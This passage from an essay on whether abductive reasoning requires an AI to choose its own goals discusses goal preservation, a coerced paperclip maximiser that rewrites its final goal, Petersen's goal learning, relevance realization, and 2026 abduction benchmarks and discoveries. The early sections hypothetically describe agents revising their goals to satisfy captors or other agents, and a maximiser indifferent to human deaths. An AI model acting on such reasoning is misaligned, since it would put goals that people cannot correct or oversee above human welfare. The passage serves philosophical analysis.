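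His reply to the two lists of thoughts is more useful for abduction. A thought can be accessible to a system in the weak sense that the system can consider whether it is true, or in the strong sense that the system can also conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, an intelligent system will find out that "The moon is made of green cheese" is false. A Go program could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but if it takes "utility" to mean games won, it will correctly conclude that it does not, as long as the number of wins stays the same.

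Explanations of why the pump stopped don't depend on the reasoner's goal in this way. "The bearing is worn" is true or false whether the reasoner cares about water, paperclips or Go, so its goal doesn't prevent it from concluding that the statement is true. Explaining what people do may require ideas about value, but the reasoner can treat these as facts about those people. For example, if an opponent turns down a bribe, the Go program may need the hypothesis that she considers winning by bribery dishonourable. It can accept this explanation without caring about honour itself.

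When Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers online, one reader offered a version of AIXI with limited computing time as a counterexample, because it is extremely intelligent and keeps its goal. Another participant replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all, so it cannot show that a system that does will keep them. Müller and Cannon had already noted in the paper that AIXI leaves no room for revising its reward. The reply supports their claim about general intelligence, but accepting it means granting that an ideal explainer could do without the ability to question its goals. That point applies less to real machines, because AIXI, unlike them, considers every possible program and so never has to choose a frame.

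A different reader imagined an agent that moves skilfully between frames but uses this skill as a lawyer might, to defend whatever position it already holds. A fixed conclusion is an obstacle to abduction, but a fixed goal need not be. A lawyer who has already decided how a fire started will investigate it poorly, while one who is committed only to the client may investigate very well, because the defence will fail if the other side knows more about the fire.

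The authors' general answer was that purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited, and that any intelligence general enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals. They acknowledged that they had no theory of how goals are related, and that a reasoner might have to keep some goal in place to judge anything. That possibility is close to Häggström's view.

### Changing a final goal for instrumental reasons

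Häggström describes an exception to the rule that an agent has reason to keep its final goal. A more powerful system captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its own goal. (Under functional decision theory, a controversial theory partly designed to make agents resist blackmail, it might refuse.)

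Häggström had described many other cases of this sort in 2020 with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy. In these, too, the way other agents would respond gives a system reason to rewrite its goals. Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might do so:

- Potential partners may refuse to deal with an agent unless they can see that keeping its word is one of its final goals.
- Other agents may have preferences about its goals, which it may want to satisfy or frustrate.
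- It may already have the goal of becoming a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.
- Part of its goal may take up a lot of memory and almost never affect what it does, so that deleting this part saves more than it costs.

In all these cases the agent stops being an instrumental reasoner in the strict sense, because it has revised a final goal. But it used ordinary reasoning about means and ends to decide that it should. So even if abduction did require the ability to replace final goals, designers could provide that ability by letting an instrumental reasoner edit its own goals. The agent would not need any insight into which goals are worth having.

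These changes also have little to do with explaining anything. The paperclip maximiser has to understand its captor well enough to know that the threat is real, and it does this while it still has its old goal.

### Learning what the goal is

The goals so far have been clear, but real instructions seldom are. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is only 20 nanometres long or would snap when first used. A designer could not program all the answers in advance, so a system with any but the simplest goal must learn what its goal is. Petersen argues that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it.

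Petersen recognises that it sounds impossible for a system to correct its own final goal. If the system corrects the goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the system has not learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot change a person's goals unless the person already has some other goal.

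He responds with specificationism, the view that part of practical reasoning is making vague ends more definite. The standard for doing this is coherence among the system's beliefs and possible versions of its goal. He thinks coherence is too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a system that learns that a material doesn't exist should drop the aim of making paperclips from it. The system's goal also guides its inquiries, since a system whose goal is to make strong, light paperclips has reason to study materials.

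Petersen then argues that a system trying to make sense of its goal would consider what its designers wanted from it, then what other people want, until its reasoning came close to ethics. He gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical. One reason for caution is that a system might not need to learn a goal that is precisely specified, such as making as many copies as possible of one exact object.

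One of the methods he discusses resembles abduction about goals. The system assigns a probability to each of several possible utility functions and chooses the action that does best on average. Suppose the owner says "Find out why the pump stopped", and the program thinks it 70 per cent likely that the owner wants to prevent another stoppage and 30 per cent likely that the aim is to claim on the warranty. It can write one of two reports:

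| | Value for prevention | Value for the warranty | Average at 70/30 | Average at 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the chain of causes | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Report on the failed part and its age | 0.1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

At first, the program should write about the chain of causes. If the owner then asks when the pump was bought, the probability of a warranty claim might rise to 80 per cent, and the program should write about the part instead. A warranty claim is the hypothesis that best explains the owner's question.

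The program has revised its estimate of what the owner wants, but its final goal has always been to give the owner a useful explanation. Petersen would say that there is no sharp line between finding means to a vague end and deciding what the end is. He may be right, but this doesn't support the view that instrumental reasoners are incapable of abduction. If making a vague goal definite counts as choosing one's own goals, a program that works for its owner can choose its goals. If it doesn't, the need to interpret instructions is no evidence that abduction requires a free choice of goals.

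### What each step of abduction needs

The technician may drop a subgoal, interpret a vague instruction, or abandon the owner's aim for a different one. Bostrom notes that people often seem to change their final goals when they are really finding out what those goals are. The first two kinds of change occur throughout abduction:

| Step | A subgoal that may change | Something to interpret |
|---|---|---|
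| Choosing what to explain | Stop investigating a flicker in the voltage | Which contrast the owner has in mind |
| Generating candidates | Look for causes outside the pump | How far back a useful cause must lie |
| Ranking them | Look for records of similar stoppages | How much accuracy the owner would give up for simplicity |
| Testing | Test the bearing before resetting the breaker | What an hour's delay costs |
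| Accepting one | Reopen the case if the pump stops again | How bad each mistake would be |

A program that couldn't make these changes would explain poorly. For example, it would keep testing the bearing after learning that someone had fitted a new one that morning. But the goal of finding what stopped the pump is enough to justify every change in the table, so the program never has to replace that goal.

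The hardest case is a bad question, such as Kepler's question of why there are exactly six planets. A program whose only final goal is to answer it might discover a seventh planet and have nothing else to aim at. Armstrong mentions a similar case, an intelligent agent whose goal is to disprove a basic rule of logic within the logic that contains it. He thinks an agent could have this goal and would quickly realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. Letting the program choose another goal would help, but so would giving it a broader goal from the start. A reasoner that wants to understand the heavens can drop the question about six planets as a mistaken subgoal. Designers can avoid much of the problem by giving a program both the question and the aim behind it.

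### Relevance and being alive

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, come closest to arguing directly that abduction needs purposes of the reasoner's own. Their co-authors include the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who earlier developed the idea of relevance realization, the process by which an agent picks out what matters in its situation. They hold that a reasoner cannot form hypotheses for abduction until it has framed the problem, and that no algorithm can do this framing by itself. In its best form, the argument runs roughly as follows:

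1. The world contains an indefinite number of features that might matter, and nobody can list them in advance.
2. Before it can form hypotheses, a reasoner must turn this open situation into a definite problem.
3. It cannot do so by calculation alone. To calculate what is relevant, it would first have to decide what to include in the calculation, and so on without end.
4. What ends the regress is that some things are good or bad for the reasoner itself.
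5. Things can be good or bad for a system only if it has goals of its own, and only living things have these.

The last step rests on how living things are organised. A living cell makes the enzymes that run its chemistry, and the chemistry supplies the materials for new enzymes and for the membrane that holds the cell together. If the process stops, the cell dies. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that a cell has at least one goal of its own, which is to keep producing itself. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison is already picking out what is relevant to that goal. But a machine gets its purpose from outside. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) uses the same contrast between living and algorithmic systems to argue that artificial "agents" will never be proper agents.

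The argument improves on the one from frames because it explains why relevance is related to goals and also applies to the formation of hypotheses, where a fixed list does the most harm. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, add that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and infer that algorithms cannot discover new ones. New uses can matter to an explanation. For example, the pump's inlet screen may be missing because a neighbour took it to use as a barbecue grill.

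But a program doesn't need a list of uses to suggest a new use, just as it doesn't need a list of sentences to write a new one. A language model can combine what it has learned about wire screens with what it has learned about cooking. Roli and colleagues are right that no list would be complete, but this does not show that a program will overlook the neighbour's barbecue.

Jaeger and colleagues would call such a program a mimic. They hold that an algorithm cannot frame a problem for itself and never faces the problem of relevance, because it works in a small world where every problem is already well defined. They accept that an algorithm can imitate the way organisms find what is relevant, but argue that it could never capture the whole process. A partial imitation may still be good enough for abduction. People overlook relevant facts too, so a machine could miss some of what organisms notice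 and still explain most stoppages as well as a technician does.

The regress has a similar weakness. An organism escapes it because evolution and experience have shaped its responses, so it can attend to something without first calculating what to attend to. Training can shape a neural network's responses too. Jaeger and colleagues answer that the designers of a learning system still supply a frame, if only indirectly. That is true, but evolution also gave the bacterium its responses to sugar and poison, which the bacterium did not choose.

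The bacterium also shows that a system can have its own goal without choosing it. It cannot decide that something matters more than staying alive. If it still meets the requirement, then the requirement is only that a goal arise from the system's own organisation, and the system need not be free to revise its final goals. Jaeger and colleagues do describe organisms as adjusting their goals, but for a bacterium this means, for example, avoiding poison before seeking sugar, both of which serve its survival.

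It is also unclear how sharply an organism's goals differ from a machine's. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior commitments, including a standard for which goals are meaningful. Without such a standard, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees would have the goal of doing so. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that cells produce themselves whatever standard anyone adopts, but someone still has to show that this difference matters to explanation. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), pursuing a goal requires an arbitrary choice of what to value and a lasting internal state that keeps track of the choice. A machine can have such a state regardless of who made the choice.

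Suppose a self-maintaining pumping station needs running water to survive, and an ordinary diagnostic program works for an owner who needs the water just as much. If both have the same evidence and the same ability to learn, the leaves and the missing screen are relevant to both. The station might have a stronger claim to care about the answer. To show that the station would also be better at finding the answer, a defender of Jaeger and colleagues would have to identify a hypothesis that only the station could form.

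## Testing a system for abductive reasoning

A single score for correct answers doesn't show how a diagnostic program reached them or why it made errors. The program can name the right fault through sound reasoning at every step or by chance. When it names the wrong one, it may never have generated the right hypothesis, or it may have ranked it too low or stopped testing too soon.

### A test for each step

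A tester who causes the faults on purpose knows the right answers and can examine the steps one at a time:

| Step | What the program receives | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to explain | A day's readings with one early sign of a breakdown, and no question | Whether it investigates the sign, and how many harmless flickers it pursues as well |
| Generating candidates | A stoppage and no list of faults | Whether the true fault is among its first few suggestions |
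| Ranking them | A list of faults and the maintenance records | How far its probabilities are from those that Bayes' rule gives |
| Testing | The same list with the price of each inspection and repair | How much more it spends than the cheapest plan |
| Accepting one | The cost of each kind of mistake | Whether its decision changes when the costs change |

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends tasks that each isolate one ability. It also recommends keeping the test items private, varying their format and difficulty, having outsiders audit the results, and giving the same tasks to a broad sample of adults.

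Many tests of abduction are multiple choice. These measure only how well a system ranks explanations, because whoever wrote the options has already generated them. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) gave medical cases to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The right diagnosis was in its top three 98.7 per cent of the time when it ranked diagnoses from a list, but 63 per cent of the time when it had to come up with three itself.

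Open-ended questions avoid this fault but are harder to mark, since a story can have several good explanations. A common shortcut is to measure how closely an answer resembles one that a person wrote. On one set of surprising events, DeepSeek-V3.2's explanations came closest to the human ones by this measure. But in direct comparisons, GPT-5.4's explanations beat the human ones 84 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's did so only 54.5 per cent of the time. Direct comparisons can also be unreliable, because the judge is often another language model, which may have the same biases as the models it assesses.

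Test items published on the web may also end up in the next model's training data, along with their answers. The model can then recall an explanation instead of finding one. Testers can prevent this by keeping items private, or make it less likely by setting them in invented worlds.

### From the 2020 story test to recent models

Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues published the best-known test of abduction for language models in 2020. Each item gives the beginning and end of a short story and two candidates for what happened in between. For example, a woman might leave a window open when she goes to work and come home to a mess. A burglary would connect the two observations, but a day when nobody came near the house would not. People chose the better candidate 91.4 per cent of the time and the best model of 2020 did so 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

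Salimi and colleagues gave this test and several others to eleven models: five Qwen models from Alibaba, three Llama models from Meta, DeepSeek-V3.2, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. They define abduction as generating hypotheses and then selecting the best one. Their definition starts from a given observation, so it leaves out the choice of what to explain, and in their tests a model cannot gather more evidence. GPT-5.4 had the best overall results:

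| Task | GPT-5.4 (%) | Average person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better middle of a short story (the 2020 test) | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| Choose the right causal link in an everyday situation | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| Solve a long detective story | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| Identify the murderer from scattered clues | 60.8 | 92.1 |
| Supply a missing fact, given a few short rules (AbductionRules) | 99.6 | – |
| Supply a missing fact in a longer proof (ProofWriter) | 21.5 | – |

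The 2020 test now does little to distinguish good models. GPT-4o, from 2024, also scores 87.2. Long stories with scattered clues are much harder. GPT-4o scored 68 per cent on the murder cases, better than GPT-5.4, but both were far below people. The best human solvers get more than 80 per cent of the detective stories right, so matching the average person on them would not be a great achievement. The low score on ProofWriter may be partly due to the marking, since several different facts could complete the same proof.

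Salimi and colleagues also pooled results from three earlier studies and found a median accuracy of 80 per cent for deduction, 42.5 for abduction and 28.8 for induction. The pooled experiments used different datasets, and people chose how difficult to make each one, so the results don't show that abduction is about twice as hard as deduction for a language model. OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5.4, so all these figures probably understate what current systems can do.

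### Explaining and entailing

A fairer comparison would use the same sentences for both kinds of reasoning. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, did this by following an early idea of Peirce's, that swapping the conclusion of a syllogism with one of its premises turns a deduction into an abduction. Their abduction problems give a rule and an observation:

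- All things that were in the bag are white.
- These balls are white.

The model has to choose between "these balls were in the bag", its negation, and "neither is a good explanation". Here the first answer is right, because coming from the bag would explain why the balls are white. If the rule is instead that all white things were in the bag, it follows that the balls were in the bag, but this doesn't explain why they are white, so the right answer is "neither". The problems therefore test whether a model can distinguish a statement that explains a fact from one that only follows from it, a distinction that logic programs do not make unless a programmer builds it in.

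There were 216 problems of each kind. The models answered them once without examples and once after seeing eight solved ones:

| Model | Abduction, no examples (%) | Abduction, eight examples (%) | Deduction, no examples (%) | Deduction, eight examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0 | 29.6 | 33.8 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.7 | 28.7 | 72.2 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5 | 28.7 | 43.5 | 49.5 |
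| Llama 3 70B | 37.0 | 75.5 | 53.2 | 84.7 |

"Neither" was the correct answer to half of the problems, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 50 per cent. Without examples, GPT-4 got all the problems in that half wrong. It almost always offered an explanation, whether or not there was a good one.

These models are old, and Abe and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens (words or fragments of words), which left no room to work through the problem in writing. The improvement in Llama 3 70B suggests that part of the difficulty was understanding what counted as an explanation. GPT-5.4 scored almost perfectly on AbductionRules, a different task that also uses short rules, which is another reason not to apply these results to current models.

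The models also showed signs of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. Without examples, GPT-4 solved 47 per cent of the abduction problems whose rule agreed with common sense and 35 per cent of those whose rule contradicted it. For Llama 3 70B with examples, the gap was less than two points. Belief bias is a fault in deduction, where only the form of the argument matters. In abduction it is a fault only if the reasoner has to take the rule as given. For example, a technician who reads in a manual that worn bearings make pumps run more quietly should trust the manual less because the claim contradicts common sense.

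### Do models prefer simpler hypotheses?

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models find the simplest hypotheses that explain a set of facts. To avoid test items that models had already seen in training, they generated small worlds with a tree of invented types, such as wumpuses. They hid some facts about each world and asked a model for hypotheses that would explain the rest.

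They marked each answer in two ways. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it also matches the hidden facts, which are the simplest explanation. A third measure gives partial credit for simplicity. If a set of hypotheses explains everything, its quality is

(average number of times each of its hypotheses helps to explain an observation) ÷ (the same average for the simplest set)

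In an example with real animals, the simplest set has three hypotheses, each used three times to explain the observations, for an average of 3. A model might instead propose five hypotheses that are used ten times in total, for an average of 2. The quality of its answer is the ratio of the two averages, 2/3, or 0.67.

The models were GPT-5.4, o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3, and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. With only one hidden fact and the shallowest tree, accuracy was generally above 80 per cent. With several hidden facts, most models' accuracy fell from above 80 per cent to below 50 when the tree gained a second level, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B. They explained nearly all the observations in the shallower trees, but they found the simplest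 explanation less often, and their success at finding it fell as the number of levels increased.

Some mistakes were plain errors, such as writing "all mammals are cats" for "all cats are mammals", mentioning things that were not in the problem, or repeating an observation as its own explanation. But one kind of answer that scores lower is easier to defend. In the animal example, the simplest set includes "all rodents are mammals", while the weaker answer says separately that rats are mammals and that squirrels are. The general statement implies both narrower ones, so it cannot be more probable than they are. The narrower answer avoids making a claim about rodents that nobody has observed. The test measures whether models unify the facts as a scientist would want, and a model could fail it without saying anything false.

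### Training abduction with rewards

If a program can check the answer to a problem, developers can also use the problem to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a reward. These experiments give direct evidence about whether a system can learn to explain by pursuing a goal that somebody else set.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond 'Aha!'*, trained separate copies of a model on deduction, induction and abduction. Their abduction puzzles consist of a tangle of if-then rules, some known facts and a target. Working forwards from the facts leads to far too many consequences, so the model has to start from the target, guess what would support it and check the guess. The reward has two parts:

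- 1 point for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format, and −1 for failing to.
- 2 points for a correct answer, and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. An answer is correct only if its premises form the smallest consistent path from the evidence to the target.

They then tested the models on seven mathematics, coding and science benchmarks unrelated to the puzzles. Abduction training raised the average score from 35.3 to 36.5 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and from 44.6 to 46.6 per cent for one with 32 billion. Further training on mathematics also worked slightly better when it started from a blend of the three copies. The larger model then reached 48.8 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent without the puzzle training.

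The gains are real but small, and they do not seem to depend on abduction in particular. Deduction puzzles helped slightly more at both sizes, and when Hu and colleagues blended the copies, the best weights were 1.0 for deduction, 0.2 for induction and 0.1 for abduction. The experiment shows that practice at working backwards can help with other problems, but not how much it improves explanations, because the benchmarks had no tasks like finding out why a pump stopped.

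Other researchers have rewarded explanations more directly. Salimi and colleagues describe RLF-KG (2024), a system that proposes hypotheses about a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts stored as links between things. It earns more the better its hypothesis reproduces the observed facts. The measure is the overlap between the set A that the hypothesis predicts and the set B that was observed:

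|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the example of two pumps on one breaker, only pump 1 has stopped. A tripped breaker would stop both pumps, so that hypothesis scores 1/2. A blocked inlet or a worn bearing on pump 1 would stop only that pump, so each of those hypotheses scores 1. The reward trains a model to fit the facts but does not train it to choose between hypotheses that fit equally well. CtrlHGen, a 2026 successor, uses smoother measures of overlap and adds a reward for meeting conditions that the user sets. GEAR (2025) trains a model to prefer sets of hypotheses that are consistent, general and varied, and needs no reference answers.

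Each of these systems improved at some part of abduction by raising a score that its designers had defined. This is what one would expect if a system doesn't need to choose its own goals to get better at abduction. The designers still have to define the right score, because rewarding a system for convincing a reader would train a different skill from rewarding it for finding the fault.

### Games without instructions

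Unlike the tests described so far, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not specify what the model has to explain. It puts an agent into a simple turn-based game without giving it the rules, instructions or a goal. The agent has to experiment to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. It therefore has to do most of the process of abduction, including deciding which things on the screen need explaining.

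The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring at launch. People with no preparation had solved all 135 games. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1 per cent. Trying everything therefore earns almost nothing, and an agent does well only if it chooses informative experiments.

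Every leading model scored below 1 per cent at first. The Foundation studied 160 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to find out why, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports several cases. In one game, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its fourth step that one action turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred from these that it should line up the container and reproduce a picture in the corner. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. In terms of the table of tests, Opus 4.7 failed to generate the right hypothesis, and GPT-5.5 kept acting on a wrong one that it had accepted because of a slight resemblance.

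The scores then rose very quickly:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up (%) | Reasoning kept between moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

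The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

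The last two columns differ in what the model can remember. In July, the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping that reasoning and summarising older material when it grew too long. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game whose first level no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed. By September, the standard set-up let a model keep whatever notes it chose.

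Some of the early failures were failures of memory and not of reasoning, since a technician who kept forgetting what they had already ruled out would also diagnose badly. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general settings that are available to every customer but not software built for the benchmark. Before the scores rose, Opus 4.6 with hand-made software had scored 97.1 per cent on the game the software was built for, where people had done the abduction in advance, and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

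ARC Prize tests an ability it calls "goal-setting", but the agents infer a goal rather than choose one. Each game has a predetermined condition for winning, which the agent has to work out. In one game, Opus 4.7 made a factual mistake about the goal, working towards the wrong target and tracking a progress bar that did not exist. An agent that discovered how to win but decided that something else was more worth doing would score nothing. The results therefore don't show whether AI systems can choose final goals, but they do count against the idea that a reasoner needs that freedom to make sense of an unfamiliar situation.

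### Whether the reasoning is only apparent

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models produce text that looks abductive without performing abduction. Unlike Larson, they accept that the models often produce good explanations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and produces text by sampling from what it has learned.
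2. It has no explicit representation of truth, meaning or causes, and nothing in the process checks an explanation against the world.
3. The people who wrote its training text did reason abductively, and their writing has the form of that reasoning.
4. So the model's output will look like abduction even though no abduction has taken place.

They add that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers, and that models generate candidate explanations but do not validate them without help from other systems.

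The second step is the doubtful one, because we can't tell what a network has learned to represent just from how it was trained. A network could become good at predicting text about pumps partly by representing how pumps work. The astrology example doesn't distinguish models from people, since a person who had read only astrology would also explain events by the stars.

If the argument is a prediction about behaviour, tests can count against it. A system that only reproduced familiar patterns should fail when those patterns mislead it, as GPT-5.5 did when it mistook a game about keys for Breakout. It should not be able to form a hypothesis about the rules of an unfamiliar game, drop it when an action has an unexpected result, and win with fewer actions than most people. GPT-6 Astra does this, and it writes out explicit rules as it plays. Floridi and colleagues could answer that the check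 comes from the game, outside the system. But a technician also needs a pump to test a hypothesis on, and we still attribute the reasoning to the technician.

The argument may instead be about what happens inside the model, regardless of what the model achieves. Evidence against that version would also have to come from inside the model. For example, researchers might find the parts of a network that represent rival explanations, strengthen one, and see the model's conclusion and its choice of tests change to match. Salimi and colleagues report that hardly anyone has yet studied abduction this way. If a defender of the argument would reject even this evidence because the process is still statistical, the disagreement is about how to use the word "abduction" and does not affect whether the model can find out why the pump stopped.

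### Whether models favour attractive explanations

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) uses Lipton's distinction between lovely and likely explanations to criticize language models. He argues that training rewards the models for text that people find compelling, so they learn to give elegant, coherent explanations whether or not those explanations are true.

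He compared how often models acted successfully with how often their explanations matched what the measurements showed. One task was to choose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions. The reasons a setting makes code faster are mostly hidden in the hardware, and the models' success rate on this task was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. The other task was to tune the settings that control how a machine-learning system trains, where the measurements reveal much more about what is going wrong. In that task, the models explained correctly more often than they succeeded, by 30 points. Their explanations were equally coherent in both tasks.

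The 61-point difference between the two tasks is large but uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 91. The study used only two tasks, which differ in many ways besides how much a model can observe, and Chacón Sartori says the result may not extend beyond them. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that a fluent explanation is right.

The evidence that models prefer attractive explanations to true ones is weaker. In the tuning task, they usually gave the correct explanation when the measurements showed it, and in the compiler task they may have lacked the evidence to find it. Sun and Saparov's results point the other way in one respect. A model that favored simplicity should have replaced separate statements about rats and squirrels with one about rodents, but the models often failed to make such simplifications. People who rate answers may care more about fluency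 and confidence than about simplicity, so the two findings are compatible, but then "attractive" needs a more precise definition.

A direct test would vary how attractive an explanation is while keeping its probability the same. Suppose a log shows that someone switched the pump off at noon. A tester could ask a model to choose between this explanation and a neat story in which last night's storm washed leaves through the missing screen, blocked the inlet and overheated the motor. In a second version, the log would support the storm story, and the dull explanation would be false. If the model chose the true explanation equally often in both versions, over many such pairs, that would count against Chacón Sartori's claim. If it did worse when the truth was dull, he would be right, and the remedy would be to reward models for explanations that pass a check rather than ones people like to read.

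## Finding explanations in science, diagnosis and other real work

A check is more useful when it is quick and easy to carry out. Solutions to old ciphers are easy to check because anyone can apply a proposed key to the text and see whether the result makes sense. In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose language models solved dozens of these ciphers, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that most of those on his list had been solved with AI since mid-September.

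### Ciphers and lost source code

One of the new solvers, the AI engineer Carter Church, was looking for a code that would show what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that he chose an 1809 letter to Marshal Auguste de Marmont, who was on the Adriatic coast, far from any other French troops. Napoleon had told his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to let Marmont know where the other armies were. Church set the goal and chose the question himself, then gave the model one prompt and one blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal.

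The scan shows about 1,300 marks, which the model sorted into 155 different signs. Common letters have several signs each, so counting how often each sign occurs reveals little. While searching the web, the model found a partial key that the historian Daniel Tant had catalogued as a code between Eugène and a General Grammont. Nobody had connected it with this letter. "Grammont" may have been a slip for "Marmont", and the model tried the key, which gave the meaning of 33 signs, covering about a third of the text. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, the model worked out the rest with its own solver, which used simulated annealing. This method makes random changes to a trial key and keeps the improvements, but early on it also accepts some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck.

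Church says there is almost no chance that a wrong key would produce coherent text that also fits the history. A formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1949 supports him. The number of signs of text needed to identify one key is roughly the uncertainty about the key, in bits, divided by the redundancy of the language, which is about 3 bits per letter in ordinary prose. If each of the 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, the uncertainty is 155 × log₂ 26, or about 729 bits, and about 240 signs of text are enough. If each sign could stand for any of 1,000 letters, syllables or words, about 515 would be enough.

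Shannon's formula applies to the key as a whole, so single signs can stay doubtful. The News' *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* mentions five that are still ambiguous because they appear only once. Napoleon's surviving instructions to Eugène, which describe what the letter should contain, provide evidence from outside the cipher. Tomokiyo has marked the cipher as solved. He expects some others to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help with them. Very short messages may also remain unsolved because, by Shannon's formula, many keys may produce readable text, and then no amount of work will show which is right.

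Hobbyists have also used AI to recover the source code of commercial video games. A publisher normally sells only the finished program, a long series of machine instructions, and the hobbyists want human-readable code that would produce it. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* that AI was doing work that used to take teams of volunteers years. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026), the task suits AI agents because a computer can compare the result with the original.

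Here too people set the goal and chose the game. The system infers source code, which is tested by checking whether it turns back into the same program. But a perfect match doesn't prove that the original programmers wrote the same code, because the names they gave to quantities usually disappear from the finished program. Code in which a number is named "fuel" and code in which it is named "time left" can produce identical instructions. Someone who wants to run the game on a new machine can use either version, but finding out what the programmers had in mind requires other evidence.

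### The enzyme system beside the repeats

Biologists can seldom check an explanation this quickly. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its language model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CRISPR is a bacterial immune system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. It includes a row of DNA repeats with fragments of viral DNA between them, and RNA copies of these fragments guide an enzyme to matching viruses.

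Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explains that the company formed a research group that spring to see whether general AI models could speed up discoveries that begin when a scientist notices something odd. The group's researchers chose the subject, reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. AI agents then ran the search, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. The agents had a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports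 for people to read.

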